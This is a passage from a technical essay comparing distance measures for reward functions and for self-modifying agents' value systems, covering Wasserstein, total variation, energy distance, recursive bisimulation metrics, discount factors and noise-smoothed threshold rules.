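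For reward functions, the weights come from the coverage distribution. In the three-state world, EPIC gives exactly the Pearson distances in the table if the coverage distribution gives the states the weights shown. Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC gave similar results for a range of coverage distributions they tested, but the three-state example shows that the results can't be similar for every distribution. They recommend broad coverage of plausible steps, for two reasons. Broad coverage limits the damage from one wrong reward value, because each reward's influence on the canonical form is proportional to the probabilities of its action and next state. Leaving out unlikely or impossible steps reduces K and tightens the bound on regret.

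Bounds like those for STARC hold for any positive weights in the norms, but their constants depend on the weights. The worst regret between u and v over all lotteries is 0.19 whatever the weights. Their Pearson distance is 0.09 with equal weights but 0.86 with a weight of 0.1% on c. In the second case, the constant L in the lower bound can be no more than about 0.22, so a large distance guarantees much less about the worst regret.

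We can also use regret to decide when a weight of zero is correct. If c can never happen, the most the agent with u can lose is the difference between a and b, which is 0.1. The agent with v always takes b when both are available, so by u's measure it loses the full 0.1, and the two agents are opposites for those choices. If c remains possible, even rarely, the agent with u loses at least nine times as much from a mistake about c as from a mistake about a and b. Giving c no weight would then hide the most important thing on which the two agents agree.

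## Averaging over random self-modifications

An agent that changes its values at random has a probability distribution over its next value system, so comparing two such agents means comparing two distributions. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, models a self-modifying AI system by assigning a probability to every state it could be in, including its goals. He notes that these probabilities can change smoothly even when the agent changes abruptly. Suppose an agent switches from value system u to value system w when a noisy signal exceeds a threshold. Because of the noise, a slightly stronger signal may only raise the chance of a switch from 50% to 51%. Without the noise, the same small increase could take the agent from certainly keeping u to certainly switching to w.

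The coin agent becomes u or w, each with probability 50%. Several natural ways of averaging give wrong results for this agent, even when it modifies itself only once.

### Averaging the utilities

The average of u = (1, 0.9, 0) and w = (0, 0.1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which represents indifference among the three outcomes. Anyone who relied on the average would expect the coin agent to accept any of them, but it will insist on either a or c.

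The average also depends on arbitrary units. If we write the first value system as (10, 9, 0), which is equivalent to u, its average with w becomes (5, 4.55, 0.5), which is also equivalent to u. So the agent's average value system is total indifference in one set of units and u in another. Moving both functions to the circle first fixes the units, but u and w are opposite points on it, so their average is the centre, which again represents indifference.

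The error is small when the possible value systems are close together. If an agent becomes u or v with equal chance, the average is (0.95, 0.95, 0), about 5 degrees from each. The average is also useful to someone who must choose on the agent's behalf before its new values are known. They can pick the option with the highest average utility, if there is a reason to treat the units as comparable. That option is a compromise between the agent's possible future selves, so we can't infer from it what any one of them wants.

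### Averaging distances between independent draws

Another approach is to draw a value system at random for each agent, independently, measure the distance d between the two, and average over all possible draws:

D(P, Q) = E[d(X, Y)], with X drawn from P and Y from Q.

In *A new concept of probability metric and its applications*, Łukaszyk proposed this average as a distance between random quantities, now called the Łukaszyk–Karmowski distance. When we compare the coin agent with itself, the two draws match half the time and are opposite half the time, so the agent is on average 90 degrees from itself. Łukaszyk acknowledges that the distance from a random quantity to itself can be nonzero, which breaks the first axiom of a metric.

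Castro, Kastner and colleagues note in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the self-distance is zero only when the result is certain, and otherwise measures how spread out the distribution is. They also show that a distribution can be farther from itself than from something else. On the circle, their example becomes an agent equally likely to adopt any value system between 0 and 60 degrees, the arc that ranks a over b over c. Its average distance is 20 degrees from itself, but only 15 degrees from an agent that always holds (1, 0.5, 0), the middle of the arc.

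The construction is popular because it takes little compute, since it requires no optimisation and a program can estimate it from samples. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, used it for this reason to compare the situations that a learning program may face. They call a distance of this kind a diffuse metric, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but allows self-distances to be positive. The coin agent's 90 degrees is how far apart two copies of it will end up, on average, if they toss separate coins.

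### What the mean distance from u leaves out

Two agents can have the same mean distance from u but differ in how much the agent with u loses when they choose for it. The coin agent ends up at distance 0 or 180 degrees from u with equal chance, so its mean distance is 90 degrees. An agent that is certain to adopt z = (1, 0, 0.58) also has a mean distance of 90 degrees. If the agent with z picks one of the three outcomes for the agent with u, it picks a, their shared favourite, and the agent with u loses nothing. The coin agent picks a or c with equal chance, so half the time the agent with u loses everything at stake.

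The mean distance from other reference points doesn't help either. For any value system on the circle, the distances to u and to w add up to 180 degrees, so the coin agent's mean distance from each one is 90 degrees. An agent certain to become indifferent has the same mean distances, under the convention that places total indifference 90 degrees from everything.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance pairs up the two agents' possible value systems as favourably as it can before averaging. Such a pairing, or coupling, is a joint distribution for X and Y in which X still follows the first agent's probabilities and Y the second's. The distance is the smallest average that any coupling achieves:

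W(P, Q) = min E[d(X, Y)] over all couplings of P and Q.

Independent draws are one possible coupling, so W is never larger than the Łukaszyk–Karmowski distance. The coin agent is at distance 0 from itself, because the best coupling pairs u with u and w with w. Only one coupling exists between the coin agent and an agent that always holds u. It leaves half the probability in place and moves the other half 180 degrees, so the distance is 90 degrees. Another agent tosses a coin between v and v's opposite, (0.1, 0, 1). Pairing u with v, and w with v's opposite, moves all the probability by 10.4 degrees, so the Wasserstein distance between this agent and the coin agent is 10.4 degrees. Independent draws would put these two similar agents 90 degrees apart.

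If d is a metric, so is W. W also limits how much the agents' expected effects can differ. If some loss changes by at most k for each degree of change in values, then the agents' expected losses differ by at most k · W, because under the best coupling the losses within each pair differ by at most k times the distance between the paired values. Choices from a fixed set of options can violate this condition, since an agent that values a and b almost equally may switch between them after a tiny change in values.

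Under Wasserstein distance, the coin agent and the agent with z are both 90 degrees from u, so distance from u alone still does not show the risk. But the two agents are also 90 degrees from each other, so Wasserstein distance distinguishes them.

Distances estimated from samples are generally biased, as Castro and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper. If we observe ten self-modifications from each of two identical coin agents, the numbers of switches to w will usually differ by chance, and each extra switch by one agent adds 18 degrees to the estimated distance. The estimate averages about 32 degrees, although the true distance is 0. With a thousand observations of each agent, it still averages about 3 degrees.

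### Total variation

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is also the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, regardless of how far it moves. It is therefore the Wasserstein distance built on the all-or-nothing distance from the first section, and it has the same faults as that distance.

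Goertzel mentions Wasserstein distance and total variation as suitable ways to compare distributions but does not choose between them. Either would work in the threshold example, where raising the chance of w from 50% to 51% gives a total variation of 0.01 and a Wasserstein distance of 1.8 degrees. But if the agent is certain to make a tiny edit to its value for b, Wasserstein distance barely changes, while total variation jumps to 1. Total variation is therefore a poor choice for agents whose values can shift gradually.

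Total variation is still useful for limiting how much the probability of a particular event can differ between two agents. If their total variation is 0.01, the probabilities that they will prefer c to a differ by at most one percentage point. Because no two value systems are more than 180 degrees apart, the Wasserstein distance is at most 180 times the total variation.

### Energy distance

Energy distance repairs the average over independent draws by subtracting the spread within each agent:

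E[d(X, Y)] − ½E[d(X, X′)] − ½E[d(Y, Y′)],

where X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws for the same agents. The usual definition, as in *An Efficient and Distribution-Free Two-Sample Test Based on Energy Statistics* (2017), is twice this amount. According to *From Kinetic Theory to AI* (2025), Gábor Székely introduced the idea in lectures in the mid-1980s, by analogy with Newton's potential energy. For the coin agent and itself, the result is 90 − 45 − 45 = 0, as it should be.

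With angles, however, energy distance can also be zero between different agents. Suppose a second agent tosses a coin between z and its opposite, (0, 1, 0.42). Both of its possible value systems are 90 degrees from u and from w, so the average angle between the agents is 90. The spread within each agent is also 90, so the energy distance is again 90 − 45 − 45 = 0, even though the two agents are always 90 degrees apart after their self-modifications. Lyons (2019), in *Strong Negative Type in Spheres*, gives this example of two opposite pairs at right angles. Liu and Xu (2026), in *Strong Negative Type of Star-shaped Manifolds*, show that any two different opposite pairs give an energy distance of zero, whether or not they are at right angles.

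A formula in Lyons's proof explains why. The angle between two value systems is proportional to the share of half-circles that contain one but not the other, so energy distance equals 180 degrees times the average, over all half-circles, of the squared difference between the two agents' chances of ending up with values in that half-circle. Each half-circle consists of the value systems that rank one particular lottery above another. Energy distance with angles therefore compares how likely the agents are to make each single choice. An agent that tosses a coin between opposite value systems is equally likely to choose either lottery in any pair, apart from exact ties, so the distance between any two such agents is zero.

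We could tell the two agents apart if each made two choices without changing its values in between. If the agent that becomes u or w prefers a to b, it also prefers b to c. If the agent that becomes z or its opposite prefers a to b, it prefers c to b. A distance of zero is defensible if each agent will make only one choice after changing, but wrong if it will make several.

Lyons proves that if the value systems the agents might adopt include at most one pair of opposites, the energy distance computed from angles is zero only between identical distributions. *Association and Independence Test for Random Objects* (2025) describes a space with this property as having strong negative type.

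The problem disappears for all distributions if d is the straight-line distance between points on the circle. Opposite value systems are then 2 apart, and value systems at right angles are √2 apart. For the two agents whose coins are at right angles to each other, the result is 1.41 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.41. Lyons notes that raising the angle to a power between 0 and 1, such as its square root, also works. The problem returns if the straight-line distance is squared because, as *From Kinetic Theory to AI* points out, energy distance then depends only on the means of the two distributions. Both coins have their mean at the centre of the circle, so squaring repeats the mistake of averaging utilities.

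| Pair of agents | Independent draws | Wasserstein | Total variation | Energy, angles | Energy, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always u; always v | 10.4° | 10.4° | 1 | 10.4° | 0.18 |
| always u; always z | 90° | 90° | 1 | 90° | 1.41 |
| always u; u or w | 90° | 90° | 0.5 | 45° | 0.50 |
| u or w; same distribution | 90° | 0° | 0 | 0° | 0 |
| u or w; v or its opposite | 90° | 10.4° | 1 | 0° | 0.09 |
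| u or w; z or its opposite | 90° | 90° | 1 | 0° | 0.41 |

Energy distance has two problems, even with straight-line distances. First, it can violate the triangle inequality. With angles, for example, the coin agent is 45 degrees from "always u" and 45 degrees from "always w", but those two are 180 degrees apart. Taking the square root restores the inequality, because energy distance is the square of a pseudometric, as Castro and colleagues (2023) show. Second, energy distance subtracts the spread, which makes a risky agent look close. In the table, it puts the coin agent nearer to u than the agent with z is, even though only the coin agent may reverse every preference. Energy distance is easy to estimate from samples and is a good way to test whether two agents have the same distribution, but Wasserstein distance is a better measure of how far apart they are.

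### Mean, quantile or worst case

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Probabilistic metric space* describes keeping the whole distribution of distances and summarising it at the end, instead of averaging early. For an agent compared with a fixed u, this means reporting the probability of each size of change. If a single number is necessary, the choice of summary matters most when large changes are rare.

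An agent's next self-modification might move it 1 degree from u with probability 99%, and all the way to w, 180 degrees from u, with probability 1%. Its mean distance from u is then 0.99 + 1.8 = 2.79 degrees, and almost two thirds of that comes from the rare reversal. An agent that always moves 2.79 degrees has the same mean. The mean is also hard to estimate. A record of 100 self-modifications has a 37% chance of containing no reversals, in which case the estimate is 1 degree. With one reversal the estimate is 2.79 degrees, and with two it is 4.58.

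A high quantile has the opposite weakness, because it ignores anything rarer than its cut-off. The 95% quantile is the smallest distance that the agent stays within at least 95% of the time. For this agent it is 1 degree, the same as if reversals never happened. If the chance of a reversal rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, the quantile jumps from 1 degree to 180.

The quantile distance also violates the triangle inequality. Suppose one agent always holds u, and two others each have an independent 4% chance of switching from u to w. Each of these two agrees with the first agent 96% of the time, so its 95% quantile distance from the first is 0. But the two disagree with each other 7.7% of the time, so the 95% quantile distance between them is 180 degrees.

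The worst case for the agent with rare reversals is 180 degrees, even if the chance of a reversal is one in a billion. If random changes can produce any value system, every agent has the same worst case, so the worst-case measure is as uninformative as the all-or-nothing distance.

The average over the worst 5% of cases avoids some of these problems. It is 36.8 degrees for the agent with rare reversals, compared with 2.79 degrees for the agent that always moves 2.79 degrees. It also changes gradually as the probability of a reversal changes. But it needs even more data than the mean, because it uses only one observation in twenty.

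The right summary depends on what the distance measures. If it measures regret in the utilities of an agent A with utility function u, the mean is the right choice by A's own standards, because a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function already includes A's attitude to risk. Suppose A must let another agent pick one of the three outcomes. If that agent is certain to hold v, A loses 0.1. If it starts with u but has a 1% chance of switching to w, A's expected loss is 0.01. A should prefer the second agent, even if the decision is irreversible.

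Averaging angles has no such justification, since nothing in the axioms makes one change of 180 degrees as bad as 180 changes of 1 degree. A mean angle should therefore be reported with the probability of a change larger than a stated size, such as 90 degrees. A high quantile suits a designer who has enough data to estimate it and can tolerate a known failure rate. The worst case is appropriate when the set of possible modifications is limited and the probabilities are unreliable, for example because an adversary can choose the modification. None of these summaries shows whether a large change came in one jump or in many steps. Determining that requires a record of the steps.

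### Shared causes

Wasserstein distance, total variation and energy distance depend only on what each agent may become. They leave out whether the two agents change together. Take two coin agents, each with an equal chance of u and w:

- If they toss separate coins, they end up 90 degrees apart on average.
- If the same event determines both results, such as an update that both receive, they always end up with the same values.
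- If one becomes u exactly when the other becomes w, they always end up 180 degrees apart.

All three distances are 0 in each of these cases because the two distributions are identical. The actual link between the agents is one possible coupling of these distributions. Wasserstein distance uses the coupling with the smallest mean distance, so it is a lower bound on the mean distance between the agents' actual values. If a shared event determines both results with probability s, and the agents otherwise toss separate coins, the mean distance is (1 − s) · 90 degrees.

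A distance between distributions is enough for choosing between two designs, since only one will be used. For two agents that must work together, the relevant number is the average distance between their values under their actual coupling. Estimating it requires recording both agents' values after the same events. Separate records of two coin agents, for example, are compatible with any mean distance from 0 to 180 degrees.

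When agents' values change through a shared cause, the agents can be closer to each other and still be riskier for a third party. Suppose the agent with u relies on two others, each with a 1% chance of switching to w, and needs at least one of them to keep u. If they change independently, the mean distance between them is about 3.6 degrees, and both switch in 1 case in 10,000. If a single cause switches both, the mean distance is 0, but both switch in 1 case in 100.

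## Including the self-modification rule in the distance

Agents A and B both start with u. A never changes its values, but at each step B has a 10% chance of switching permanently to w, which would make it want the reverse of what A wants. Until B switches, every snapshot distance between the two agents is 0, even though B will almost certainly switch eventually. The chance that it has switched is 10% after one step, 65% after ten and more than 99% after fifty.

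We could compare the probability distributions over what the two agents may have become after some number of steps. The Wasserstein distance between these distributions is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If u and w are at distance 1, the result is 0.1 after one step, 0.65 after ten and almost 1 after fifty, so it depends on which step we pick. A recursive distance includes every step and gives later ones less weight.

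### Adding the future to the snapshot

The construction comes from research on bisimulation, a strict notion of sameness for systems that move at random between states. Two states are bisimilar if they look alike now and have the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. In *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems*, Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999) objected that this notion is too sensitive, because a slight change in one probability can make two systems non-bisimilar. They replaced the yes-or-no test with a family of distances, one for each discount factor c. In their simplest example, one process makes a single transition with probability p and the other makes it with probability q, so the distance between them is c·|p − q|. If both processes must take another step first, the distance is c²·|p − q|.

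Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, where each state carries rewards. Their distance adds the difference in immediate reward to the Wasserstein distance between the next states, and they suggest 1 − γ and γ as natural weights. Putting a snapshot distance in place of the reward difference gives a distance for self-modifying agents:

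D(s, s′) = (1 − g) · d(s, s′) + g · W(s, s′).

Here s and s′ are the complete states of two agents, including their present values and anything else that affects what they become, such as the self-modification rule. d is the snapshot distance between their present values, and g is the discount factor. W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of their next states, computed using D as the distance between states. The definition is circular because the distance between two agents depends on the distances between the agents they may become.

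For A and B, the circle is easy to resolve. Let C be an agent that holds w for good, and let d be the Pearson distance, which puts u and w at distance 1. Neither A nor C ever changes, so D(A, C) = (1 − g) + g · D(A, C), which gives D(A, C) = 1. A and B agree at present, so their snapshot distance is 0. At the next step, B is still B with probability 0.9 and has become C with probability 0.1, so

D(A, B) = g · (0.9 · D(A, B) + 0.1), and therefore D(A, B) = 0.1g / (1 − 0.9g).

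The distance is 0.09 at g = 0.5, 0.47 at g = 0.9 and 0.91 at g = 0.99.

D is a pseudometric if d is one. With finitely many states and g strictly between 0 and 1, D is zero exactly when two agents are bisimilar, meaning they hold equivalent values now and have the same chances of moving to each group of bisimilar agents. So two agents with different code but the same behaviour are at distance 0.

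### Why there is exactly one solution

A circular definition might have no solution or several. To rule this out, we can insert any guess at all the distances into the right-hand side of the equation, which gives a new set of distances. If two guesses differ by at most ε for every pair of agents, then the average distance under any pairing of next states also differs by at most ε between them, and so does the smallest average. The equation multiplies that difference by g, and the snapshot term is the same for both guesses, so the two new sets of distances differ by at most gε.

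Since g is below 1, each repetition of the calculation brings any two guesses closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one set of distances satisfies the equation, and the repeated calculation converges to it from any starting point. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) uses this argument. Their paper on finite systems instead starts with all distances at zero. Each round can only raise the distances, which can never exceed 1, so they must converge.

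The proof also gives an algorithm, which sets all distances to 0 and then repeatedly applies the equation to every pair of states. With g = 0.9, the computed distance between A and B is 0 after one round, 0.009 after two, 0.19 after ten and 0.46 after 44. Ferns and colleagues show that the error after n rounds is at most gⁿ, so 7 rounds are enough to bring the error below 0.01 at g = 0.5, 44 at g = 0.9 and 459 at g = 0.99.

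Each round requires a Wasserstein distance for every pair of states. For n states, Ferns and colleagues estimate that a round takes about n⁴ log n operations, so doubling the number of states multiplies the work by more than 16. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives a higher worst-case operation count for each Wasserstein distance, which would raise the total to n⁵ log n. Ferns and colleagues also tested a shortcut based on total variation, which ignores how far probability moves. On a grid of 25 squares, it was 100 to 10,000 times faster. But at a high discount factor, when they merged states within a chosen tolerance of each other, the shortcut went abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them.

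### Rules with the same odds at every step

The recursive distance can separate agents that have the same distribution of values at every moment. Suppose two agents hold u now. The first tosses a coin once, at the next step, and then keeps u or w for good. The second tosses a new coin at every step. At any future step, each agent holds u with probability 50%, so comparing their distributions step by step always gives 0. The recursive distance between them is g²/2, or about 0.41 at g = 0.9. Even under the best pairing, where both first tosses land the same way, about half the time after that the second agent disagrees with the first. A partner who needs several consistent decisions in a row would notice the difference.

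W still uses the most favourable pairing at each step, so the recursive distance between two copies of B is 0, even though separate copies will usually switch at different times. In *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) compare this approach with the MICo distance, which draws the next states independently. With independent draws and g = 0.9, two copies of B are 0.31 apart. This is the relevant figure if the copies switch independently and must work together.

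A rule may also depend on what other people do. Suppose that B has its 10% chance of switching only at steps when someone offers it an edit. Ferns and colleagues take the largest distance over all possible actions, which here means an offer at every step, so the distance from A at g = 0.9 is again 0.47. If offers come at random, at one step in ten on average, the chance of a switch is 1% a step and the distance is 0.08. *Metrics and Continuity in Reinforcement Learning*, by Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, calls the version with the maximum conservative because it keeps two states apart as long as some sequence of actions can distinguish them. Using the maximum is a reasonable precaution against an adversary who can make offers at will, but when the frequency of offers is known, averaging over them gives a more realistic figure.

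### What the discount factor decides

If the comparison ends after each step with probability 1 − g, the recursive distance is the expected snapshot distance when the comparison ends, under the best pairing. Zurek and colleagues convert a discount into a chance of stopping in the same way. The average number of steps before the end is g/(1 − g), which is 1 at g = 0.5, 9 at g = 0.9 and 99 at g = 0.99. B takes ten steps on average to switch, so its distance from A is small when the comparison usually ends sooner than that and large when it usually ends later.

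The choice of g therefore also determines which agents are closest to A. The table compares B with an agent that holds v permanently and with one that is certain to switch from u to w at step 50.

| g | Average steps before the end | A and B | A and "always v" | A and "w from step 50" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.61 |

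At g = 0.9, an agent that will certainly reverse all its values is much closer to A than one that will always have a slightly different favourite. This ordering is right if the agents will run for a few steps, but if they will run for years, g is too low.

The purpose of the comparison can settle the choice. Suppose that the agent with u lets another agent pick one of the three outcomes at every step. The agent with u loses nothing by relying on A. If it relies on B, it loses nothing until B switches, and then loses everything at stake at each step. Its average loss from relying on B, with a step t steps ahead weighted by (1 − g)gᵗ, equals D(A, B). More generally, Ferns and colleagues prove that their distance limits how much the value of two states can differ, provided that g is at least as large as the discount factor used for the value. If the agent with u discounts its own future at 0.99,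 its loss from relying on B is 0.91, but a recursive distance computed with g = 0.5, which violates this condition, would put B only 0.09 from A.

The discount factor also depends on the length of a step. A factor of 0.9 per day corresponds to about 0.9956 per hour, so using 0.9 with hourly steps would shorten the horizon from nine days to nine hours.

The choice of g hardly matters for some questions, such as which sequences of systems converge. Desharnais and colleagues regard that question as more important than the exact distances. According to van Breugel, Sharma and Worrell (2008), in *Approximating a Behavioural Pseudometric without Discount for Probabilistic Systems*, the same sequences converge for every discount factor below 1. For example, as B's chance of switching falls towards zero, so does its distance from A, whatever the value of g below 1. The speed does depend on g. To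 come within 0.01 of A, B needs a switching chance of about 1 in 100 at g = 0.5, but about 1 in 10,000 at g = 0.99.

### Leaving out the discount

Zurek and colleagues point out that researchers often choose a discount factor for mathematical convenience. Setting g to 1 would avoid the choice, but the proof above then fails, because a round no longer brings two guesses closer together. The equation also becomes useless, because the snapshot distance has weight 0 and setting every distance to 0, including the one between A and C, is a solution.

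One remedy is to drop the weight 1 − g and add up the differences over all steps. Zurek and colleagues define this total as the value of a game. One player chooses actions that expose a difference between two states, and the other responds with matching actions and a pairing of the next states. The value is unique even without a discount, but it can be infinite. It is infinite for A and B because B will certainly switch and then disagree with A forever.

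Another remedy defines the distance as the probability that the agents will ever visibly differ, under the pairing that makes this probability smallest. The distance is always between 0 and 1, but it can jump when an agent changes only slightly. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, give an example with the same structure as A and B, in which the chain never leaves one state and leaves the other for good with probability ε at each step. The distance is 0 if ε is 0, but 1 for any ε above 0, because the chain is then certain to leave the second state eventually. An observer who can only estimate ε could never establish that the distance is 0.

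The distance between two agents can depend greatly on whether it counts any disagreement or the share of time they disagree. In their example of two coins, one agent chooses between u and w with equal chances at every step, and the other chooses w with a 51% chance. Over unlimited time the agents are certain to differ at some step, so the undiscounted distance is 1. But under the best pairing they differ at only 1% of steps, and the recursive distance between them, starting from the same values, is 0.01g. The share of time spent in disagreement is more useful for routine decisions, but a single disagreement may be enough to matter when a decision is irreversible.

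Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, found exactly when the undiscounted distance avoids such jumps. For two bisimilar states, small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in the distance if and only if some pairing is certain to bring both into the same state eventually. Two agents that switch permanently to w, with chances of 50% and 49% per step, pass this test if they share the state w, and the distance between them is only about 0.02. A and a copy of B with a switching chance of 0 fail it, since each stays in its own state forever. The paper extends the condition to states that are not bisimilar and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for checking it, which adds little to the time needed to compute the distance.

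Van Breugel and colleagues showed that a computer can also approximate the undiscounted distance, but their method relies on a general decision procedure for statements about real numbers instead of the simple repetition above. *Coalgebraic Behavioral Metrics* (2017) notes a further drawback for deterministic automata, systems whose next state is never random. Without a discount, the distance between any two of their states is 0 or 1, so it doesn't show whether the states differ early or late.

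Desharnais and colleagues also propose an asymptotic distance, which compares systems only by their long-run behaviour. It suits agents whose values fluctuate at first and then settle. It would be a poor guide to an agent that could do irreversible harm before its values settle.

### Abrupt rules

The recursive distance exists even if an agent changes its values abruptly. The proof requires a bounded snapshot distance, finitely many states and g below 1, but does not require similar agents to have similar futures. An agent that runs on a computer with fixed memory has finitely many states, so in principle the result covers any such agent.

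Continuity can fail because two agents may be close today but far apart under the recursive distance. A and B are the extreme case. Their snapshot distance is 0, so no multiple of it can bound their recursive distance of 0.47. A and B separate because they have different rules, but agents with the same rule can also separate if the rule reacts sharply to small differences in values.

Changes to the rule are less troublesome as long as g is below 1. Ferns and colleagues prove a bound on their effect. With the weights used here and a snapshot distance of at most 1, changing the rule's probabilities alters any recursive distance by at most 2g/(1 − g) times the largest total variation between the old and new probabilities. The multiplier is 18 at g = 0.9 and 198 at g = 0.99, so an error of 0.001 in the rule could cause an error of up to 0.018 or 0.198, respectively. A distance with g close to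 1 therefore needs a much more accurate model of how agents change.

If value systems can vary continuously, as on the circle, there are infinitely many states and the proof needs further conditions. Ferns and colleagues assume the following, restated here for agents:

- The states form a complete separable metric space, which means that no limit points are missing and that a countable set of states comes arbitrarily close to every state. The circle meets this condition.
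- The snapshot distance is bounded and varies continuously with the agents' states.
- The rule is weakly continuous. If a sequence of present states approaches a limit, the average of any bounded continuous quantity over the next states must approach its average at the limit.

Under these conditions, each round of the algorithm on the circle turns one continuous distance into another. The errors shrink at the same rate for all pairs, so the final distance is continuous too. A rule that reverses an agent's values when they cross a threshold violates the third condition. Since that rule is deterministic, we can still add up the discounted snapshot distances along the two agents' paths to get a distance, but it jumps at the threshold.

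Even when the self-modification rule is continuous, agents with nearly identical values can have a large recursive distance. For example, a continuous rule might move agents away from a tipping point on the circle, doubling their angle from it at every step until they are 90 degrees to one side, where they stay. Two agents that start 0.18 degrees apart, with the tipping point midway between them, are 180 degrees apart after ten steps. If we divide angles by 180, their snapshot distance is 0.001 and their recursive distance at g = 0.9 is 0.39. Starting them a thousand times closer together lowers the recursive distance only to 0.14, because they need just ten more steps to end up 180 degrees apart.

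The discount must outweigh the growth for the distance to stay in proportion to present differences. Suppose that one step of the rule multiplies the Wasserstein distance between two agents' values by at most L. If gL is below 1, the recursive distance is at most (1 − g)/(1 − gL) times the snapshot distance. For the rule that doubles angles, L is 2, so g = 0.4 gives a factor of 3, but no such bound holds for g of 0.5 or more. Le Lan and colleagues require the same kind of condition to ensure that small differences between states cause only proportionally small differences in the value of actions. A designer can always meet the condition by lowering g, but the distance then leaves out most of the future in which the agents separate.

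### A threshold blurred by noise

Goertzel claims that probabilities can change smoothly even when an agent changes abruptly. This matters for his metagoals, which are goals about how other goals may change, because the theorems behind them assume continuity. He does not say what kind of noise would be enough to make the probabilities change smoothly.

We can test the claim on a rule that flips an agent's values by 180 degrees if their angle on the circle, plus some noise, exceeds a threshold. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. One agent starts half a degree below the threshold and another starts half a degree above it. The lower one has a 40% chance of flipping, and the upper one has a 60% chance. Under the best pairing, both agents flip or neither does in about 80% of cases, and they remain 1 degree apart. In the other 20%, only one flips, and they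 end up 179 degrees apart. The average distance is about 36 degrees.

The table gives the average angle between the agents after one self-modification, for two starting distances and several amounts of noise. The agents always start on opposite sides of the threshold and equally far from it.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Agents 1° apart | Agents 0.1° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 4.6° | 0.46° |
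| 2° | 36° | 3.7° |
| 0.2° | 177° | 36° |
| none | 179° | 179.9° |

So Goertzel's claim is correct for this rule as long as there is some noise. Bringing the agents closer together always brings their expected futures closer together. But the less noise there is, the closer the agents have to be for their expected futures to be close. For agents near the threshold, flips add about 72/σ degrees for each degree of present difference, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in degrees. This is 36 degrees when σ is 2 and 360 when σ is 0.2, but the rate falls as the expected distance approaches its maximum of 180 degrees. Without noise the rate has no bound, since agents on opposite sides of the threshold end up almost 180 degrees apart however close they were.

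This magnification also increases the recursive distance. Suppose the rule acts only at the next step and the values then stay constant. At g = 0.9, two agents 1 degree apart have a recursive distance of about 33 degrees with noise of 2 degrees, and about 161 degrees without noise.

More noise smooths the rule and reduces the magnification, but only by making the rule less reliable. To bring the effect of flips down to 1 degree per degree, σ would have to be about 72 degrees. An agent 72 degrees below the threshold would then still reverse its values 16% of the time.

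The noise must also enter before the comparison with the threshold. If the agent first decides whether to flip and the noise then shifts its new values by a degree or two, agents on opposite sides of the threshold still end up almost 180 degrees apart. The noise must be spread over a continuous range as well. If it is either +1 or −1 degree with equal probability, the probability of a flip jumps from 0 to 50% when the agent comes within 1 degree of the threshold, and from 50% to 100% when it is 1 degree past it.

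Uncertainty about the agent's present values can have the same smoothing effect. If an observer knows an agent's angle only to within a few degrees, the forecast changes smoothly as the estimate approaches the threshold, even if the rule contains no noise. The forecast is a sound basis for planning, but the rule's actual outcome still changes abruptly at the threshold. Measuring the agent's values more precisely would make the forecast change more sharply.

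For rewards that jump, Ferns and colleagues recommend a related technique, which replaces each jump with a steep but continuous curve that stays as close to the original as one likes. The flipping rule could be smoothed in the same way, and the smoothed rule would satisfy the conditions for a continuous distance. But a closer approximation needs a steeper curve, so the magnification grows without limit as the error shrinks. The steepness is also a problem for one of Goertzel's theorems. Another of his theorems requires only continuity, but this one requires each step to bring distributions closer together, and a rule that turns a difference of 1 degree into 36 pushes them apart near its threshold.

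## Representing values in many dimensions

The value systems in the running example fit on a circle because there are only three outcomes. A realistic agent has preferences over thousands of outcomes. To compare such agents, we need to choose coordinates, the list of numbers that represents each agent's values. The list can contain one number per outcome, as it has so far, or one number for how much the agent cares about each named value, such as honesty or comfort. A statistical method can also find the coordinates in data about the agent, such as the internal activity of a neural network.

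### Rescaled and duplicated coordinates

Suppose the list of outcomes contains a single c but 100 versions each of a and b, with the versions of each differing only in details that no agent cares about. The angle between u and v grows from 10 degrees to 73, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The angle between u and (1, 0.1, 0) only goes from 50 degrees to 48, so (1, 0.1, 0) is now closer to u than v is. Duplicating an outcome has the same effect as raising its weight, so whoever writes the list sets the weights, even if they mean to count every outcome equally.

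Named values also lack a common unit. Suppose we describe the same three agents by their preference for a over b, measured as the utility of a minus the utility of b, and their dislike of c, measured as the average utility of a and b minus the utility of c. This gives (0.1, 0.95) for u, (−0.1, 0.95) for v and (0.9, 0.55) for (1, 0.1, 0), so u is 12 degrees from v and 53 degrees from (1, 0.1, 0). If we change the unit of the first value so that its coordinate is multiplied by ten, u is 93 degrees from v and 40 degrees from (1, 0.1, 0).

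Coordinates that a program learns can be just as arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study models that predict each entry of a table by multiplying two learned lists of numbers term by term and adding the products. Doubling a coordinate in one set of lists and halving it in the other leaves every prediction the same but changes the angles within each set. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the point to neural networks, where any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the information but can change the cosines.

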